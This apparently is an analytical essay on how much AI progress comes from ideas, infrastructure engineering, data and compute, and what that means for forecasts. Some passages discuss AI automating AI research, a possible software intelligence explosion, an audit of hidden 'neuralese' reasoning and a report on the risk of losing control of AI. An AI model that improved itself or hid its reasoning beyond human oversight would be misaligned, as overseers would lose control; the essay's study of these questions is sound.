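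According to Epoch AI, each year from 2018 onwards leading training runs used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before and lasted about 1.5 times as long. If each chip had kept failing at the same rate, the number of failures per run would have grown about 2.6-fold each year. To keep its goodput level, a team would have had to get much better at recovering from faults.

The value of infrastructure work depends on what would have happened without it. As a hypothetical example, suppose utilisation stays at 40% for five years, but the old software would have reached only 5% on the new cluster. The new software is then worth a factor of 8, even though a graph of utilisation would be flat. Measuring the real factor would require running old software on a new cluster at full size, which would be very expensive.

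Byrnes does not think these gains can explain decades of exponential progress, because they are limited. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a team at 21% can get less than a fivefold speedup, while the compute behind leading models grew more than a thousandfold in five years at Epoch's rate. He guesses that optimisation might make a particular setup 20 times as fast as a careless first attempt, and perhaps 3 times as fast as a version people had already worked on for some months.

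The ceiling can move, however. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training with four-bit numbers, which chips can process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. It measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so the result can exceed 100%. Byrnes would count most of this as hardware progress, since the new chips had to support the format, and he notes that no format can go below one bit. But engineers still have to write the software and find out which parts of the calculation work with such imprecise numbers. The ceiling applies to one type of chip and one way of training, and they face a new one whenever either changes.

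Byrnes also uses the ceiling to criticise Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei writes in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2-fold and a few as large as tenfold. They can be changes to a model's architecture or "simply a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". He guesses that such progress now comes to about fourfold a year.

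Byrnes finds this far too high for real improvements in method and suspects double-counting. In his example, a company trains at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster has new network problems. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. Byrnes thinks Amodei might count that recovery as a 1.5x multiplier.

Suppose the company doubled its number of chips. Its delivered compute rose by a factor of 1.33 at first (2 × 40/60) and by a factor of 2 after the repair. Multiplying 1.33 by the engineers' 1.5 gives the correct total of 2. But a count of operations already includes the full doubling, so multiplying it by 1.5 wrongly gives a threefold increase. The engineers' work can be counted under either compute or algorithms, but not both.

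That makes the charge a fair warning to people who multiply Amodei's fourfold figure by a separate figure for growth in compute. It is less clearly fair to Amodei, who doesn't do this in the essay. He measures multipliers in money, as when a company gets the same result for $5 million instead of $10 million. He also says that an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that his own figure includes them. A measure in dollars counts infrastructure work in full, because a cluster that wastes less time trains each model for less money. The drawback is that it also counts cheaper chips. Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training language models.

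Byrnes offers one of the few attempts to put a number on infrastructure work. In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. These numbers are guesses, which he chose to be plausible and to multiply to 600. On a logarithmic scale, they would attribute about a fifth of the gain that cheaper hardware doesn't explain to infrastructure other than data.

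### How much of it is data

Data is the largest factor in that list, and Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it is the largest in general. He thinks better training text accounts for most of the progress that compute can't explain, which analysts usually call "algorithmic". His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, although he describes their architectures and training setups as practically identical. Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions that resemble the tests, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Millidge also points to companies that sell labelled data, two of which had revenues of about $1 billion each.

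He admits he has no detailed evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes". To test it, he proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model with each pairing of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the oldest text to the newest gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and moving from the oldest recipe to the newest gave 3.7.

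Those two numbers multiply to 44, but changing both gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with the features that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the separate gains overlap, so the ratio between them is a rough guide at best. Patel and Han themselves also raise the possibility that small models gain more from carefully chosen text than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything.

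Patel and Han's result does not necessarily contradict the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues assign to two changes, because the studies tested different things. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so their experiment leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest change in the other study. Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested all their models on the same collection of text, so they could not measure the benefit of a better one. The studies also scored models differently, and a model trained on school-style questions may get much better at answering them without getting any better at predicting random web pages.

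If data did contribute this much, some of the credit should move from named methods to infrastructure work, which includes building data pipelines that extract text from billions of web pages and remove duplicates. Some data progress doesn't come from infrastructure, though, such as paying doctors to write questions. Training a classifier to pick out useful pages is arguably a method.

Patel and Han argue that the work on models mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by keeping training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. They include both FlashAttention and mixture of experts in this work. Their experiment couldn't measure that benefit because every run was small and because they counted operations regardless of how long they took.

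### Systems skill inside the compute term

Small experiments reveal little about the largest models, so some researchers analyze published models statistically instead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, by its training compute, the period when it came out, the company that made it, and a remainder not explained by the other three.

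Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, but it mattered much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2, the best model in the early period, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the best in the late period. They summarise this as 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Between those two models, compute grew about 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Companies differed in efficiency by a factor of up to 61, but mainly in how well they made small models.

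The comparison depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for models of this kind. By their equation, GPT-4.5 is also unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, as one would expect if its compute had been overestimated. When they dropped all the models with such estimates, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier.

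Mertens and colleagues list "engineering excellence" among the things that might make one company more efficient than another, but their equation can capture only some of it. They calculate compute from the number of weights and tokens, so the company effect measures how well a developer turns a given number of operations into a score. It doesn't measure how many operations the developer gets from its chips.

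Two companies with the same methods and data could each own a copy of the invented 10,000-chip cluster, with the first running it at 20% utilisation and the second at 40%. The second would get twice as much compute in the same time. In the equation, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so a doubling adds 0.24. If the first company's model scores 50%, the second's should score about 56%. The equation would attribute all six points to scale and none to the company, although only the engineering differed.

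The compute term therefore partly includes systems skill, but differences in utilisation alone can't explain much of the growth in compute. Even a rise in utilisation from 10% to 50% between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 would account for a factor of 5 out of 5,000, or 19% on a logarithmic scale, and the published figures show no sign of such a rise. Most of the growth must have come from more chips, faster chips and longer runs, which depend mainly on money and progress in chipmaking.

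A larger part of the compute term may depend on engineering in another sense. Without software for training GPT-4.5 across several clusters, OpenAI would have had to train a smaller model, however many chips it owned. But the software would have been useless without the chips, so the engineers' share of the result can't be expressed as a percentage.

If developers published chip-hours alongside weights and tokens, readers could calculate utilisation. Reflection did so for Beam, so readers can calculate that only about an eighth of its GPUs' peak capacity over 22 days went into training the model. OpenAI has published none of these figures for GPT-4.5.

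## What forecasters can infer about breakthroughs and scaling

Several of the best-known forecasts hardly use the history of ideas, so the complaint's last premise, that forecasters rely on lopsided histories, is true of only some forecasters.

### What forecasts take from the past

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when someone could train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, and the nervous systems of all our ancestors together performed perhaps 10⁴¹ during evolution. Cotra used these figures, and several in between, as "anchors" for the compute needed to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, and her median date was about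 2050.

This calculation draws on past growth rates for chip prices, budgets and algorithms. Hernandez and Brown's measurement implied that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower algorithmic progress, with one halving every two to three years, partly because benchmark scores can exaggerate real progress. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander has pointed out that this choice may have made her forecast date more than a decade too late. Differences in halving time compound, so over ten years a halving time of two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain, while the eight months that Ho and colleagues later estimated gives more than 32,000-fold.

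Cotra's mistake was about a rate, and she could have made it just as easily if published histories had given cluster engineers full credit. In a 2022 update, she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to qualify, and that training it might take less compute than she had thought. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two more years.

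The forecasting model that the AI 2027 team published in December 2025 starts from the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, then adds the effect of AI on research. Research in the model needs coding labour, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing what to try. AI takes over the coding first and the choosing later. The historical inputs are again mostly growth rates, but one of them is the growth in human research effort. A forecaster who estimates it from a record that leaves out whole teams could get it wrong.

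Among forecasts, Ilya Sutskever's most resembles a history of ideas. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he divided recent machine learning into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He thought the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what models could do. He also pointed out that the great ideas had needed little hardware. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64.

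Sutskever was by then running a research company with far less computing power than its largest rivals, so this belief was convenient for him. It also fits poorly with his own memory of 2012, which he counts as the start of the age of research. He recalls that Krizhevsky's fast GPU code settled his doubts about AlexNet that year.

The premise is mostly wrong about forecasts like Cotra's but mostly right about informal ones like Sutskever's. Informal forecasts may well persuade more people, because readers can follow them without a spreadsheet.

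### Two arguments from the same history

The breakthroughs view holds that transformative AI needs new ideas comparable to the largest past ones. As an argument from history, it goes roughly like this:

1. Past jumps in what AI could do followed named ideas.
2. The abilities still missing need jumps of the same kind.
3. Ideas that good are rare.

It would follow that transformative AI is probably a long way off, or at least that nobody can schedule it.

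The claim that past jumps came from new ideas has some support, but it is too sweeping, and a skewed record weakens it. If historians record named ideas but leave out the engineering, they will find a named idea at every jump, whether or not that idea was what had been missing. AlexNet's design, for example, would have looked familiar in 1989, and by 2012 mostly the data, chips and code had changed. The Transformer fits the claim well, since it accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and reasoning models fit it too.

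The published record also affects the claim that breakthroughs are rare, and for that claim missing ideas matter more than missing engineering. If we count three jumps between 2012 and 2025 (AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models) and assume that jumps arrive at random, the 95% interval for the long-run rate runs from one every 21 years to one every 18 months. The chance of at least one more within five years is about 21% at the slow end and 97% at the fast end. Disagreement about which events to count adds more uncertainty. If companies have hidden further ideas, as OpenAI hid o1's for four months, the true rate is higher than this count implies.

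Correcting the historical record wouldn't refute the claim about missing abilities, because the claim concerns models that don't exist yet. Sutskever defends it by saying that today's models generalise far worse than people do. Checking this requires testing the models, since knowing who maintained OpenAI's clusters doesn't show how well models generalise.

The scaling view holds that existing methods, run larger and improved step by step, are enough. Its argument from history has three claims too:

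1. The core architecture has changed little since 2017.
2. Capability has risen with training compute.
3. More compute will therefore be enough.

Secrecy weakens the claim about architecture, because outsiders can inspect only the models whose weights are public. In the one partial check so far, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models had an architecture that let them think in "neuralese", an internal code, instead of English. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports in a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice* that all four said no. The answers rule out one change, but the companies could still have altered much else.

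The correlation between compute and capability is well supported, and Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the best models to compute. But after companies bought chips, people spent years learning how to split models across them and how to restart jobs that failed every three hours. Capability rose when a skilled team managed to use more compute. A forecast that more compute will keep raising capability therefore assumes that such teams will keep succeeding with clusters ten or a hundred times larger.

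Counting the engineers left out of the published history would make the next tenfold increase in compute look more expensive and less certain than counting only the chips. So I don't think the history supports the argument, which people sometimes make, that scale must deserve more credit if ideas get too much. The missing engineering does support the scaling view in a more limited way, because a company can hire more engineers and give them deadlines but can do little to speed up a discovery.

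### Forecasting without causes

The best reply to all this is that a forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what caused it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. The horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. That trend already reflects whatever produced it, whether ideas, debugging or money, so crediting different people wouldn't change the measurements.

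This reply is good as long as the causes keep growing together as they did before, but the growth rate has already changed once. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Over three years, the old rate multiplies the horizon by 27 and the new one by about 1,000. A forecaster has to choose between the two rates and can't do so from the trend line alone.

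The commentary gives a causal reason to expect growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on compute. While that share is small, it can rise very fast. A company that raises it from 1% to 50% increases its reinforcement learning 50-fold without buying more chips. After that, it can at most double the share, and further growth requires a bigger budget.

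Knowing a cause doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already included most of the faster growth. The slowdown may still come in 2027, but it had not reached Anthropic by October 2026.

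Knowing what caused past progress matters most when one input changes and the others don't. Three such cases come up often in debates about AI, and the usefulness of the public record varies greatly among them.

### If compute stops growing

A treaty, a chip shortage or nervous investors could hold training compute where it is. What would then happen to algorithmic progress?

Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but it would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute comes from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

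If growing compute drove much of the past improvement in algorithms, progress would probably slow sharply once compute stopped growing. This also affects policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. It also proposes restricting research on algorithms, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from growing compute, the limit would work for longer on its own, and there would be less need to police research.

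But Forethought points out that the same evidence could support the opposite forecast. If each level of compute makes new methods worth using, past progress is weak evidence of how many will become useful at the level where growth stops. A freeze at 10³² FLOP might leave researchers with many improvements to find that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. More compute also makes a good method easier to spot. In 2026, a badly built Transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM and a good one 1,000 times better, so researchers would notice the improvement in either case.

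All of this evidence concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models rarely do. Nobody has measured the relationship well enough to fit a curve to it.

Byrnes argues that infrastructure engineers now work hard just to keep utilisation level as clusters grow. If the clusters stopped growing, the engineers could work on raising it instead. A team that raised utilisation from 21% to 60% would get nearly three times as much training from the same chips. That is a substantial gain, but it equals about nine months of growth at the recent rate of 4.2-fold a year, and the team could not repeat it. Forecasters will miss this gain if they don't know about infrastructure work, and will expect far too much if they extrapolate it.

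### If AI takes over the engineering but not the ideas

AI systems already write a lot of code, but it is much less clear whether they can choose good research questions. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers see today's use of AI in research as the start of a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

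How much faster would research go if AI sped up only the engineering? That depends on how much of the work is engineering. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

The shares in this table are invented.

| Engineering's share of the work | Engineering five times as fast | Engineering instant |
|---|---|---|
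| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Someone who learned the field's history from its famous papers would probably pick the top row and conclude that automated engineers hardly matter, while someone who had worked on a cluster might pick the bottom row. The formula is crude because it treats the work as a queue of separate tasks and leaves out the time people spend waiting for experiments to finish. Faster engineering could also let researchers test ideas they would otherwise have dropped.

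#### Returns to software research

A more ambitious version of the forecast asks what happens when AI does all of the research, ideas included. Economists of AI describe this with a parameter *r*, the returns to software research. It relates cumulative research effort to the efficiency of the resulting software:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^*r*

If doubling all the effort ever spent also doubles efficiency, *r* is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2.

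An *r* of 1 is the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. With *r* at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. With *r* at 1, doublings come at a steady pace. With *r* at 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and the formula soon reaches an infinite value, so in practice it stops being a good description. People call this runaway case a software intelligence explosion.

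Writing for Epoch AI, Ho says that published estimates of *r* fall both above and below 1. Analysts estimate *r* by dividing the number of doublings in efficiency by the number of doublings in cumulative effort, and both counts can be wrong.

Uncounted labour can inflate *r*, as an invented example shows. Efficiency rises eightfold, or three doublings, while the effort of the researchers the analyst knows about grows from 100 person-years to 400, or two doublings. The analyst therefore estimates *r* at 1.5, and an explosion looks likely. But the analyst has missed the infrastructure staff, whose effort grew from 100 person-years to 1,200. Total effort rose from 200 person-years to 1,600, or three doublings, so *r* is 1.0.

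Whatever the size of the hidden group, the estimate is too high only when hidden labour grows faster than visible labour, and too low when it grows more slowly. If the infrastructure staff had also grown fourfold, from 100 to 400, the total would have doubled twice and *r* would still be 1.5. Author lists went from four names to several hundred in a few years, which might suggest faster growth, but companies may just have started listing a larger share of their contributors.

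Adding the missing staff can also make the estimate of *r* worse. These studies usually measure efficiency as performance per FLOP, which leaves out most gains from systems work. An analyst who counts the engineers' hours but not those gains will put *r* too low, so the calculation should include both or neither.

The other inputs are no more certain. The estimates Ho discusses assume that software progress reduces the compute needed threefold a year, but he now thinks tenfold is closer, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In the formula above, that change alone roughly doubles *r*. But Ho also knows of no model that treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress. If larger training runs produced much of the measured gain, that gain has been wrongly attributed to research effort, and the true *r* is lower.

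The need for full-size experiments is a further obstacle. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Automated researchers would need big clusters to find out which ones work at large scale. Ho leans against an explosion for reasons like this, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

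#### What two laboratories have reported

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own research from AI. Some components of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

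One would expect this if writing code takes up only a modest part of the work, if the time saved goes into checking what the AI wrote, or if the gains are real but have not yet reached a finished model.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement as one of the main reasons for the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement may conflict with the report less than it appears to. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than AI doing the research alone. More models had also come out since October. But the report compared progress with a trend, and Kavukcuoglu seems to have given no number, so a forecaster should give the report more weight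 until DeepMind publishes a newer measurement.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found something quite different at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there reviewing results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance explained about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

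If AI assistance made up 80% of a doubling, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. By Amdahl's law, AI that helped only with engineering could produce that speedup only if engineering were at least 44% of the work, even if it cut engineering time to zero. So either engineering is a large part of what Anthropic does, or AI is already helping with the ideas.

The doubling is uncertain, however. The estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The low end is hard to tell apart from DeepMind's "no significant acceleration". Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

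Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it does compound is the uncertainty that *r* was meant to capture, and one doubled growth rate at one company is not enough evidence to settle it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

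### If a newcomer has money but no experienced team

Suppose a rich company with no history in AI decides to build a leading model. A forecaster who literally believed that progress comes from breakthroughs, or that it comes from scaling, would expect the company to catch up quickly, because most of the important ideas are public and it can buy the compute. Only a forecaster who thinks infrastructure skill is scarce and hard to write down would expect a long delay, so this case is the best test of the complaint that published history gives infrastructure work too little credit.

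Most of the evidence concerns companies with much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up through talent, copying, or training on rivals' outputs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay concludes that these approaches probably can't make up for a gap that large, and that compute is the biggest factor in who competes at the frontier.

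Ideas spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories had reasoning models within months of o1. But MiniMax and Zhipu still used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They knew roughly what the leaders had done, but they still had to work out how to do it themselves.

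Salaries are further evidence of this. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies evidently value experience highly, though the figures don't separate people who have ideas from people who run clusters.

Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, is perhaps the nearest example of a newcomer with more chips than experience. Epoch AI describes xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size, as one might expect from such a company. Still, xAI reached the frontier within about two years, and it started with researchers from established laboratories, so it never really lacked experienced people. A newcomer can also hire outside expertise, as Arcee did when Prime Intellect managed its clusters.

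Forecasters can also learn from laboratories that lose experienced people. When Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's leader in 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis said DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, citing departures from the reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. In *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking*, the firm put the odds of Google's models leading the field again at zero.

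On 30 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an independent index of model performance, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That score matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked another Google model first.

The prediction was wrong about a company that still had thousands of engineers, its own chips and years of internal documents. People who left for Anthropic and OpenAI took their knowledge with them, but the software they had written stayed at Google. A newcomer would have neither that knowledge nor that software, so DeepMind's recovery is better evidence of how much an organisation can retain when individuals leave than of how a newcomer would fare.

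### Records that would narrow the uncertainty

The most useful missing figures are probably yearly staffing numbers by role from several laboratories. They would show whether infrastructure labour grew faster than research labour, and therefore whether estimates of *r* are too high or too low. Such records exist, since METR reviewed staffing data at Anthropic. OpenAI's list of roles for GPT-4 covers a single project and gives no hours.

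Internal logs could record how long each idea waited for code, for machines or for someone to fix a fault, which a list of roles can't show. Forecasters could use those times to replace the invented shares in the table above with real ones. The logs would also include the ideas that failed, which forecasters need to judge how rare good ideas are.

Ablations at larger scale would help forecasters predict what happens if compute stops growing. Ho suggests running them and watching what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute. Gundlach told him that a lack of compute had kept their experiments small. A company could run larger ones with a tiny fraction of its budget, but publishing the results would tell competitors which of its methods work.

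In July 2026, Cotra discussed a much more radical remedy from *Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, had just published it. The plan depends on "total research transparency", which roughly means that everyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, including training code, architectures and scaling curves, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

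Her interest is in safety rather than forecasting or credit, but a historian would recognise the difficulty she describes. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies questions obviously connected to that risk, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. Under those rules, an investigator can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to discover something nobody had thought to ask about, such as the part played by an obscure piece of infrastructure.

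Cotra calls total transparency a very tall order, because companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system in which outside auditors see more than the public does. METR's assessment of Anthropic four months later was an early version of such a system. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".
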